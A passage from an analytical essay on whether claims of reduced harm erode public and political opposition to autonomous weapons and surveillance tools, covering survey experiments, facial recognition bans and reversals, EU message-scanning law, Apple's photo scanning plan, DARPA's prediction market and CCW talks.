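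The other standard objections had less influence. One group read that the risks were equal and also that officers in the chain of command would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. The assurance about accountability made no significant difference to their choice. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold anybody legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than other respondents to prefer it.

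To study the argument about human dignity, the researchers surveyed 836 people from the original sample again a month later. They asked, among other things, whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Respondents who were more concerned about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but this relationship was not significant in the groups that had read that the autonomous drone made fewer errors. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between the two ways of being killed, although 41 percent thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. When respondents explained their choice in their own words, none mentioned dignity. Some wrote that humans have compassion, and one wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

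The survey of 1,037 people also included a question related to total harm, about whether leaders would feel less restrained in using force if they had autonomous drones. The answers did not significantly predict which drone people preferred, though that analysis covered only about 160 respondents. Participants in the main experiment judged a single strike, and so harm per use. They were not told that an army with the more accurate drone might carry out more strikes. How they would weigh a lower error rate against more attacks is still unknown, but a similar experiment could easily test this.

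*Algorithmic Aversion?* predicts that if autonomous weapons identify targets more reliably than human-controlled weapons, "the public will support them". This prediction is too strong, because a third of respondents did not change their minds and the whole sample was American. The scenario also involved insurgents whom many Americans regard as terrorists, which may have raised approval of any strike.

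*Mind over Metal*, a replication published in 2026 by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, addresses two of these doubts. The researchers ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of error affected opinion similarly in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. So the part of the opposition that depends on the risk of error is not unique to Americans and does not result from hostility to terrorists.

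### Which military uses of AI people accept

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), with 1,000 respondents each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three did not involve lethal force, and one of these was analysing satellite images to find supply routes. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting ways to attack during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

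The last of these was the least popular in every country, but its average rating was below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. This looks far more permissive than the 62 percent opposition in the 2020 poll, but the questions and countries differed. A system that defends against enemy units on a battlefield is probably easier to accept than the "killer robots" of the earlier poll, and the war in Ukraine had made military drones familiar in the meantime.

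Jungherr and colleagues also measured categorical opposition, for instance by asking whether machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. People with stronger categorical objections were no less supportive of the six uses taken together, but they were less supportive of the fully autonomous system. The belief that AI benefits society predicted ratings of that system about four times as strongly as categorical opposition did. Categorical opposition could therefore support a norm against killing without a human decision, but it would do little to restrain an army that has AI pick the targets and a person approve them.

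A human who approves targets under time pressure may add very little judgement. Jungherr and colleagues mention research showing that people who monitor automated systems lose track of the situation and find it harder to intervene. If the public stops objecting once a person is involved anywhere in the process, an army can easily satisfy the objection.

People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, though the researchers had expected them to be less supportive. The researchers suggest that people who regard AI as powerful and dangerous may also think their own army needs it. The survey cannot confirm this, because it measured all these attitudes at one time and did not vary what people believed.

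Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults from the spring of 2025, in which 48 percent opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent favoured it. Support rose to 53 percent when the question supposed that another country was developing them. The weapons were no safer in the second question, and people wanted them because a rival had them. Public support for restraint can therefore fall even if every claim about the weapons' precision is false. A treaty might keep that support as long as people can see that rivals are following it. The Hague declarations of 1899 also depended on reciprocity, since they applied only in wars between their parties.

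### Moral conviction and willingness to change

Opponents of a technology often call it immoral, but this does not tell us whether evidence could change their minds. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) sort reasoning about autonomous weapons into four kinds, based on whether a person holds a view as a moral conviction and whether that view concerns the weapons' inherent character or their results. In two surveys of Americans, they found that moral conviction was common, that opponents reasoned in different ways, and that some attitudes depended on results, especially on whether the weapons would protect civilians.

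Someone who feels strongly that armies must spare civilians could condemn autonomous weapons while the weapons make more mistakes than soldiers, then demand them once they make fewer, with no weakening of that conviction. A poll in which most people call a weapon immoral is therefore poor evidence that they would still oppose it if told it reduces harm.

Psychologists have asked opponents of civilian AI more directly whether their views would change if AI proved beneficial. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers two studies and four applications, most opponents said their views would stay the same. According to an earlier abstract of the same work, most opponents disregarded both risks and benefits for three of the four applications: AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI.

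However, most participants did not oppose these uses. Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory worked on the research, also calls the people who moralize AI a minority in an introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). Most opponents were immovable, but they were part of a minority. To use invented numbers, if 30 percent of people opposed an application and 60 percent of those opponents were immovable, the immovable opponents would make up 18 percent of the public. That is enough people to start a campaign, since campaigns against weapons have usually begun with far fewer. But to establish a norm, they would need to persuade many people who do care about results.

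People may also be wrong about what would change their minds. Researchers in the drone experiment gave different evidence to different groups and counted their choices, instead of asking people to predict their own reactions. Opinion turned out to be quite flexible. Asking people whether they would ever change their view may instead lead them to state their principles. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they concern different technologies, but a combined study would be informative. Researchers could ask opponents of autonomous weapons whether lower error rates would change their view, then show such figures to a random half of them and count how many of those who had said no changed their view.

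People also consider more than harm. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans each rate twelve of 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities together predicted very accurately how acceptable people found each use: its risk, its benefit, and whether it seemed dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. A claim of lower harm addresses the first two. A government could address accountability by holding someone responsible for what the system does, but better performance would not make an unnatural use seem natural. People may call a use unnatural because they already dislike it, so Eriksson and colleagues tried to guard against this by averaging the ratings of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it.

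### Old taboos and new aversions

The experiments suggest that a claim of reduced harm weakens aversion to a new technology more than it weakens an established taboo. A nuclear strike that killed few people was less popular than a conventional one that killed very many, but a modest advantage in accuracy was enough to win majority support for the autonomous drone. Most people have heard all their lives that nuclear weapons and poison gas are abominable, so they can reject such a weapon without comparing casualties. Few have thought much about autonomous weapons, so a sentence or two about error rates can replace their assumptions.

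These studies were not designed to be compared. The drones differed in little except who chose the target and how often they hit civilians, whereas respondents in the experiment by Allison and colleagues had to weigh deaths alongside three other features. The scenarios also involved very different dangers, since a strike on Nigerian insurgents could not start a nuclear war. Part of the apparent strength of the nuclear taboo may be a sensible fear of what would follow a nuclear strike.

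Cyber weapons complicate the idea that people are averse to what is new. They are much newer than gas or nuclear bombs, but respondents liked them at least as much as conventional weapons, perhaps because they seem bloodless. Opinions seem to depend on what people associate with a weapon. People associate autonomous weapons with decades of films about murderous robots, and those associations may fade as people get used to the real systems or harden if one commits a massacre.

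Allison and colleagues propose testing autonomous weapons in the same way as gas and nuclear weapons. Including all three in one experiment, with identical casualty figures, would remove most of these difficulties. If the taboo explanation is right, respondents should approve of an autonomous strike more than a conventional strike that kills more people, but they should not favor a gas strike over a deadlier conventional one.

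The law could also change the results. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, so respondents who chose the autonomous drone were not choosing to break one. Allison and colleagues cite other experiments in which mentioning the law may have affected support for military strikes, and research suggesting people think breaking a law is wrong apart from the harm it causes. A ban might therefore strengthen an aversion that is now easy to shift, which is a reason to adopt one before anyone can show the weapons are more accurate. The mild American reaction to cluster munitions suggests a ban would have this effect mainly in the countries that joined it.

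### From respondents to governments

Respondents in these experiments read the risk of error as a stated fact, which they had little reason to doubt. In a real dispute, the army or the manufacturer makes the claim about risk and critics contest it, as they did with the failure rates promised for cluster munitions. A contested claim would probably persuade fewer people. But an army can also repeat its claim for years and support it with video of successful strikes, while respondents read it only once.

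The samples are a smaller problem. Both American experiments recruited people through Prolific, a website whose members volunteer to take surveys. In the drone experiment, 63 percent of respondents had a university degree, compared with 48 percent of the population by the researchers' figures. Random assignment makes the groups within a sample comparable, so the large shift in opinion is more trustworthy than the exact starting point of 7 percent. Choosing the less effective strike in a survey also puts no one's relatives in danger, and people might be less willing to give up military success in a war their country could lose.

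The influence of public opinion on governments is harder to establish. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which information about public opinion changed the views of senior politicians, and in which public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. Those studies also rely on hypothetical decisions. In 2023, the Biden administration decided to send cluster munitions to Ukraine despite public opposition. A plurality of Democrats came to support the decision and a majority of Republicans opposed it, which suggests that many people were following their party rather than a settled view of the weapon. If voters take their opinion of a weapon from their leaders, a survey taken before the leaders have spoken may not predict how much resistance a government would face.

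## Surveillance tools that promised to prevent crime and abuse

City councils and parliaments, unlike survey respondents, have to live with the consequences of their decisions, and some have voted on the same surveillance tool again after crime rose or the software improved. Their decisions show how opposition to a tool fares when its defenders can point to real victims. Police facial recognition, the scanning of private messages for images of child abuse, and a Pentagon plan to forecast attacks with a prediction market were all meant to prevent serious harm, and few of their opponents disputed that aim.

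### How face matching produces false alerts

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and scores how similar any two lists are. The police choose a threshold, and the software reports a match when a score exceeds it. In a retrospective search, an officer compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of faces, such as mugshots. In live recognition, the software compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find.

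A low threshold catches more people on the watchlist but also flags more strangers who resemble them. The table uses invented error rates for a crowd of 50,000 that includes 20 people on the list.

| Threshold | Listed people recognised | Others wrongly flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1 in 100 | 19 | 500 | 4% |
| Middle | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 18 | 50 | 26% |
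| High | 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 16 | 5 | 76% |

An error rate of one in a thousand sounds low, but at the middle threshold about three in four alerts are false, because there are 2,499 other people in the crowd for each person on the list. In general, suppose that n people pass the cameras and w of them are on the list. If the software recognises a share t of those people and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

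share of alerts that are correct = wt / (wt + (n − w)f)

So it matters where the police put the cameras. If the same crowd contained only two people on the watchlist, the share of correct alerts at the high threshold would fall from 76 to 24 percent. A longer watchlist also causes more false alerts, since each passer-by can resemble more faces. And if software makes a tenth as many mistakes per scan but police scan ten times as many people, the number of false alerts stays the same. Officers usually check an alert before they stop anyone, which catches some of the mistakes.

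### American bans and their reversals

On 14 May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police from using facial recognition (Mehrotra 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). The campaigners' main argument was that face surveillance would expand the government's power to track people, not that the tools made errors. Their statement, published in the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*, called face surveillance "incompatible with a healthy democracy" for this reason. A 2024 news report reposted on NewsBlur attributes a wave of state and local bans elsewhere to concerns about accuracy, after a 2019 federal study found that the tools performed worse on people of colour.

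About 18 US cities had facial recognition bans by the end of 2020, and five more passed them in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. The movement then stalled, and several places reversed or weakened their rules.

| Place | Original limit | What changed | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Near-total ban on police use | Exception in 2021 for investigating child sex crimes | A grave crime |
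| Virginia | Ban on local police use, passed in 2021 | Replaced in 2022 by rules on accuracy and use | Crime and lobbying |
| New Orleans | Ban passed in December 2020 | Searches allowed from 2022 for violent crimes | A rise in homicides |
| California | Ban from 2019 on use with body cameras | Lapsed after 2022 | An expiry date, and a failed attempt at renewal |

Dave (2022) reported in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* that homicides in New Orleans were 67 percent higher over two years than over the previous two, and that facial recognition developers were lobbying harder against bans. California's ban expired, as the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons had. According to CPO Magazine, the state senate tried and failed to make it permanent, so opponents did not have to win a vote to repeal it.

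Most of the city bans seem to have survived. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reported that 21 local governments had passed bans by March 2023 and that at least one had later eased its ban. Some police found ways around the bans, according to *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021), for which the news site The Markup examined 17 bans and spoke with local officials.

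### Accuracy or anonymity?

If the bans depended on racial error rates, legislators should have relaxed them as the software improved and cited the improvement as their reason. Virginia's 2022 law comes closest to this. It lets police use only systems whose accuracy the US government has evaluated, which treats accuracy as something a vendor can prove. But Lashrecse Aird, the former delegate who had led the campaign for the ban, told Reuters that companies wanted the law as a model for defeating bans across the country (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2022). In New Orleans, the police cited murders, not better software, when they argued for loosening the ban.

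Anchorage, by contrast, passed a near-total ban on facial recognition in 2023, when the leading software was much better than it had been in 2019. Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum* reports that one assembly member still said the technology "doesn't work" and that it infringed privacy. Improved accuracy had evidently not persuaded everyone, but we cannot tell which of the member's two objections would have been enough on its own.

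Limits on live facial recognition lasted better than limits on searching for a suspect's picture. Virginia allowed searches but barred real-time surveillance, and it did not let police use a match as probable cause for a warrant. *Project Dystopia*, by the privacy group EPIC, lists Virginia with Maryland, Montana, Utah, Maine and Vermont as states that ban indiscriminate live recognition. This fits the idea that people object categorically to losing their anonymity in public, whereas their objection to searches is mostly contingent. However, hardly any American police forces were using live recognition, so these states gave up little by banning it. Detectives already relied on searches and lobbied to keep them.

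Some cities gave up live face recognition systems they had paid for. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, says that Chicago and Detroit invested in the technology but never turned it on, after realising how much opposition it would cause. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against live recognition, but if the account is right, these decisions are better evidence of a norm than a ban on something nobody has bought. An earlier case in Tampa, Florida, is weaker evidence, because police there tried live recognition in 2001 and stopped when it had not identified a single person in their database. Better software could change that judgement.

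### Live alerts from a private network in New Orleans

New Orleans banned facial recognition and predictive policing a month after its police turned out to be using facial recognition software despite years of denials, the local news site The Lens reports in *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let police request facial recognition searches for violent crimes, according to Police Magazine (2022). It planned to require a judge's approval for each request, but the judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough. The council dropped the requirement and passed the remaining safeguards unanimously, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

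The revised law still did not allow officers to use the technology as a "surveillance tool". But from 2022 some of them received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private non-profit with about 5,000 cameras. Its founder, former police officer Bryan Lagarde, told Michigan Public (2025) that he had always been open about using facial recognition. According to Stanley, the alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, and the people arrested were not told how police had found them.

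The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 because of questions about their legality and then asked the council to loosen the law, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* quotes her telling councillors that the department had "seen the benefit of a real-time immediate alert". The council considered a law endorsing the system but refused to pass it.

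Officers were still sending photographs to Project NOLA in November 2025, according to emails obtained by a privacy researcher. The department dismissed the researcher's complaints, saying that sending a photograph to an outside group was not a "use" of facial recognition. This defence resembles the relabelling of American lasers as "countermeasures" after 1995, and it suggests that the department recognised the norm. It also allowed the department to leave the breach unpunished.

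### Europe's exceptions and Britain's expansion

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority normally has to approve each use beforehand, and a member state must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. The European Parliament had voted in 2023 for a ban without exceptions, but member states' governments would not accept one.

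The European prohibition on live facial recognition by police took effect in February 2025. In *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, Tracol (2025) asks whether American and European rules are converging. They seem to be converging on live recognition, since both start from a prohibition, but the European one has exceptions, and each country can decide how many of them to use.

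British police began using live facial recognition without a law specific to it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and because the force had not done enough to check for bias. The court did not find that scanning a crowd was wrong in itself. Police forces rewrote their policies and continued to use the technology.

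In November 2026 the government announced that it would put police use of facial recognition on a firmer legal basis. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a law allowing it only where officers believe wanted people could be present, independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could seek an injunction against a force. The condition about wanted people makes sense because it keeps cameras away from crowds where most alerts would be false. But the government is also spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans, so the number of faces scanned will probably rise a great deal.

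The Home Office reported that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching the conditions placed on them. Even if the software identified everyone correctly, police stopped 79 people whom they did not arrest for any breach, a problem that better accuracy cannot fix. Defenders can reply that such checks deter offences at a crowded event, but this use still differs from finding wanted criminals, which is how ministers usually justify the cameras.

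### Effects on crime and wrongful arrest

The Home Office's best evidence on crime comes from Croydon, in south London, where the Metropolitan Police used fixed cameras from October 2025 to March 2026. The cameras led to 173 arrests, and crime in the area was 10.5 percent lower than a year earlier. Arrests for rape and kidnapping are a benefit, but the fall in crime is weak evidence that the cameras reduced it, because the Home Office gives no comparison area. If crime in similar districts without cameras fell by 7 percent over the same months, for example, the cameras could explain at most 3.5 points of Croydon's fall. Some offenders may also have moved to the next district.

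*Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an economics paper from the University of Virginia, takes a more promising approach. It compares crime rates in Massachusetts municipalities that passed bans with rates in those that did not, a comparison that Croydon lacks. However, a ban changes little if local police were not using the software or can ask another force to run a search. Towns that pass bans may also differ in other ways that affect crime.

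Counts of wrongful arrests are incomplete. The report on NewsBlur identified at least seven innocent Americans, six of them Black, whom police had arrested after software falsely matched them. All seven had sued after prosecutors dropped the charges. People who never learn that software led police to them cannot sue over it, so the true number is probably higher. A fair test of whether the software reduces harm would compare it with what detectives would otherwise have used. That is often an eyewitness, and eyewitnesses also pick out the wrong person.

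Critics sometimes use a figure that measures something other than false matches. Loyola University Chicago's *Evolving Technology in Law Enforcement* cites an error rate of 34.7 percent for dark-skinned women, but that figure came from software that guessed people's gender rather than identifying them.

### Apple's plan to scan photographs

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photographs for known images of child abuse before uploading them to its iCloud storage. The phone would convert each photograph into a short code, called a hash, and compare it with the hashes of images that child protection organisations had already identified. Resizing a photograph would not change its hash. Apple would learn nothing about an account until roughly 30 photographs matched. An employee would then look at the photographs and report the account if they showed abuse.

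The threshold of 30 was meant to make false accusations extremely rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one innocent photograph in a million matches by chance and that a user has 10,000 of them. The chance of at least one false match is about 1 percent, so reporting every match would wrongly flag one such user in a hundred. If the false matches are independent, the chance of 30 is roughly

(0.01)³⁰ / 30! ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹³

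which is effectively zero. Apple's own public estimate was far more cautious, at less than one in a trillion per account each year. Researchers soon produced harmless images whose hashes matched on purpose, which breaks the assumption of independence, although an employee would still have had to look at the pictures.

Apple had therefore dealt with much of the contingent objection before the public debate began, but the plan still failed. Critics argued that a phone able to search for abuse images could search for any other images if somebody changed the list, and that a government could demand that Apple add pictures of protest banners. They also objected that users could not check what the hashes stood for. Apple promised to refuse such demands, but critics did not want to rely on a promise that a new law could override. The company postponed the plan within a month. *EU Council Approves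 New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) records, in a list of earlier posts, that Apple had abandoned it by December 2022. In 2023 Apple gave a reason similar to its critics' argument, that scanning for one kind of content opens the way to bulk surveillance.

Apple did keep a feature that detects nudity in messages on children's phones and warns the child. The feature examines private pictures on the device but does not report them to Apple or the police, and it met much less resistance. Most critics apparently objected more to software reporting a phone's owner than to software examining photographs.

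### The European dispute over message scanning

The European Commission proposed in 2022 that authorities should be able to order messaging services to look for child abuse, including in end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Because the company cannot read these messages, a phone would have to check them before encrypting them, much as Apple had planned for photographs. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the privacy community anoni.net, lists what services would look for: known abuse images, new abuse images, and grooming, in which adults approach children to abuse them.

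Software can match known abuse images fairly reliably, but it makes more mistakes when finding new ones or recognising grooming, because it has to interpret a picture or conversation. If such software wrongly flagged one in 100,000 messages on a service carrying ten billion a day, it would produce 100,000 false reports daily.

In November 2025, after years of deadlock and public opposition, EU governments gave up on requiring companies to scan messages, according to Digital Watch's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law*. They wanted instead to make permanent a temporary exemption from privacy law that lets companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily, as Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social network Yubo do.

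Parliament was willing to extend the exemption only in a narrower form. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* reports that members voted 458 to 103 in March 2026 for an extension to August 2027. Talks with the governments then failed, and later that month members rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, according to a second European Parliament release. The exemption lapsed after 3 April.

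Supporters of scanning said the lapse was doing enormous harm. The EPP Group, the largest in Parliament, claimed in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* that authorities were missing as many as 55,000 reports of abuse every day. That figure is probably much too high for Europe, since it would amount to 20 million a year, about as many as the main American clearing house received from the whole world in 2024. The group's claim that such reports had led to four out of five criminal investigations is more relevant, because it concerns what police did with them.

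In July the governments sent Parliament a new text. Members voted 314 to 276 to reject it, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*, but rejection at that stage required an absolute majority of 360. Parliament then amended the text to exclude any message end-to-end encrypted at any stage, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). The governments accepted the amendment on 23 July, and the exemption now runs until April 2028. France called the exclusion very broad in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), but agreed to it so that reports could resume.

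The permanent law was still unsettled in early December 2026. Negotiators had provisionally agreed by June to leave out encrypted messages. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked document in which Ireland, chairing the talks for the governments, proposed dropping the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow scanning on people's own devices. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), by a former member of Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but that was doubtful.

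Most of these critics want police to find abuse images. The Bar Association would allow searches of private messages for known material if there is concrete suspicion against a particular person and a judge approves. Parliament would go further than the governments in one respect, by requiring companies to search suspects' accounts rather than letting them choose. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, summarises the dispute as one between voluntary scanning of all users and compulsory scanning of suspects. The critics object to searching people whom nobody suspects. A lower error rate does not answer that objection, nor the fear that a government could later use the same system to look for something else.

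Child protection groups reasonably reply that police can suspect a particular person only if something has drawn attention to them, and that abuse in private messages often leaves no trace elsewhere. A coalition of children's rights advocates therefore wants a permanent legal basis for voluntary detection of abuse, including grooming. Some of the evidence governments cite is less relevant. Spain's representative pointed to more than 1,000 abuse videos that civil society groups had found on TikTok, but the groups could find those without scanning private messages.

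### The Policy Analysis Market

In July 2003, the US government cancelled a project that might have prevented terrorist attacks, within about two days of two senators publicly denouncing it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had planned the project, called the Policy Analysis Market, based on work by the economist Robin Hanson. People around the world would have traded shares in predictions about political and military events. If a share that pays $1 when a prediction comes true sells for 30 cents, traders collectively think the event has about a 30 percent chance of happening. DARPA hoped the prices would reveal information that people would not give to a spy.

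The examples on a presentation slide included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. The next day Senator Ron Wyden called the project "grotesque" and Senator Byron Dorgan called it a "betting parlor". Dorgan's phrase was an effective use of grafting because it linked an unfamiliar method of forecasting to gambling, which many people already disliked.

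The philosopher Weijers (2020) argues in *“Just wrong”, “disgusting”, “grotesque”* that officials should treat such disgust as a warning to investigate rather than as a verdict. Weijers would first separate the factual claims in an objection from the moral ones. Dorgan said the market would waste taxpayers' money because it would tell the government nothing new. This moral objection rests on a factual claim, and Weijers calls the repugnance "mistaken" if that claim is false. Weijers estimates that the market would have cost about $1 million, roughly as much as putting one more spy in the field, and cites several experts who thought it would produce useful information.

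The objection that betting on death is wrong does not depend on such facts. Weijers accepts it as legitimate for people whose other moral beliefs support it, but thinks most people would find it outweighed if the bets saved lives. Weijers thinks developers may ignore opponents who can't give any reason even after careful questioning, but should redesign or abandon the project if an objection is widespread and they find it convincing too.

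Weijers rightly argues that disgust can be a poor guide, citing a well-known effect of wording. People tend to prefer saving 200 of 600 lives for certain to a one in three chance of saving everyone. But most prefer the gamble when the same choice is described as 400 certain deaths or a two in three chance of 600 deaths. Wording can also bias people towards a technology. Weijers suggests that "Anti-Terrorism Markets" would have been a better name for the project. This name would have made the project more popular without making it work any better.

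The procedure also leaves the people who want to build a technology to decide which objections to it are mistaken. And this market's ability to save lives was less certain than phones' ability to match known images. Prediction markets have forecast elections well, but in a market on attacks, police may act on the prices. If traders expect police to respond to a high price and stop four out of five plots, a share in an attack that is certain to be attempted is worth only 20 cents. Someone who knows about the plot then has less reason to buy. DARPA never ran a trial that could have shown how much this mattered.

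The senators stopped a government from running such a market for security purposes, but they did not stop private companies from running one for profit. Although American regulators barred exchanges in 2011 from listing contracts on terrorism, assassination or war, the offshore prediction market Polymarket has since taken bets on air strikes and on whether leaders will fall from power.

### What held and what gave way

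Exceptions nearly always began with the gravest crimes. Vermont made one for child sex offences, New Orleans for violent crime, and the EU for terrorism and trafficking. The claim to prevent harm is most persuasive for these crimes, and legislators find it hard to vote against. Whether an exception then spreads depends on the tool. Police can search for one suspect at a time, so an exception for murder can stay limited to murder. But phones that check messages for abuse have to check everyone's, so an exception for one crime creates a system that could look for others.

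Private suppliers weakened limits that applied only to public bodies. Project NOLA gave officers what the council had refused them, and voluntary scanning by companies lets European governments benefit from searches they have not ordered. Companies can also strengthen a limit by withdrawing, as Apple did, or by refusing mass surveillance work, as some AI developers have.

Rising crime weakened the American bans more than better software did. Similarly, the withdrawals from the landmine treaty followed a growing threat. The effect of court rulings depended mainly on the kind of fault the court found. In the British ruling of 2020, the court criticised procedures, which police could correct. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a Russian law that required a messaging service to help decrypt messages. The court found that this would weaken encryption for all users, which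 better police procedures could not prevent.

The protection of encrypted messages is the best evidence here that a limit can survive claims that the capability it restricts would reduce harm. Several governments wanted the capability, and Parliament let the whole exemption lapse for more than three months before they accepted the exclusion. The exclusion is recent, though, and the Irish proposal shows that governments have not given up. Privacy may not be the only reason for the exclusion, since companies, banks and governments rely on strong encryption for security.

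### Reading norms from adoption records

A count of facial recognition laws can mislead because some of them permit the technology under conditions. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) includes such laws in its list of 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws on the technology. A count like this would have missed Virginia's reversal, because the state still had a facial recognition law after it replaced its ban with a set of rules.

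Votes are also ambiguous. The 311 members who voted against extending the scanning exemption may have included some who thought it too broad and others who thought Parliament had made it too narrow. Low use can result from a norm, a small budget or, as in Tampa, bad software.

Dates are more useful, because they let us check what changed just before a ban ended, as the homicide rate did in New Orleans. The months in 2026 when the scanning exemption had lapsed could be even more informative, if researchers compared how many abuse investigations police opened before, during and after them. That would measure the investigations lost to the restraint, though not how many children were abused, because unreported abuse does not appear in police records.

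The best evidence of a norm would be how people behave when they could break a rule unnoticed. Search logs, internal messages and disciplinary files could show this, but police rarely publish them. The researcher who obtained the New Orleans emails told the ACLU that he had received none dated after November 2025.

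## The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2013, when hardly anyone had used one. Defenders say these weapons could kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do. On 21 November 2026, the convention's members agreed to start developing rules, but they did not agree on whether the rules would be binding.

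### The claim that machines would be better soldiers

A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is an attacker or a frightened parent. If he waits, he may die. Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that a machine could wait, because losing it costs only money. They add that it would not panic or take revenge for a dead friend, and that it might recognise a rifle more reliably than a tired soldier can. Bode and Huelss (2017) call this the "better soldiers" argument and describe the machines' moral superiority as hypothetical. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, list practical advantages that proponents also claim, including that the weapons need fewer personnel, react without waiting for an operator, and can work without a radio link.

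Human Rights Watch replies that emotions also restrain soldiers. Some feel compassion, and some refuse to carry out a massacre, whereas a machine would do neither. Which effect matters more probably depends on the army. Obedient machines could prevent crimes if commanders try to obey the law and their soldiers sometimes lose control, but if commanders order the crimes, using machines removes the chance that soldiers will refuse.

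The argument about fear also assumes that the machine replaces a soldier at the scene. Often it would replace a remotely piloted drone, whose operator is not in danger either. Compared with that drone, the machine may be more accurate, faster and harder to jam. Resistance to jamming could increase total harm by allowing additional attacks, since an autonomous drone can still strike when jamming might have stopped a piloted one.

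Some weapons already fit the usual definition. Rosert and Sauer point to the Harpy, a munition that circles over an area and selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says armies are now deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread.

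The deployment of these weapons shows that armies find them useful, but not that the weapons spare civilians. Stop Killer Robots also cites reports linking military AI to serious civilian harm in American operations in Iran and Israeli ones in Gaza. Those reports concern military AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence about weapons that choose targets on their own. A proper test would compare autonomous and piloted drones in similar places, against similar targets, and count the people each killed by mistake. It would also have to count attacks, because total harm depends on how many there are. Armies hold most of the records needed for such a test and have an interest in which ones they publish.

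### From expert meetings to a mandate

CCW members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group first met in 2017. For years it could discuss and report on the weapons but had no authority to negotiate a treaty. The 2021 review conference told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", a mandate that Stop Killer Robots called ambiguous.

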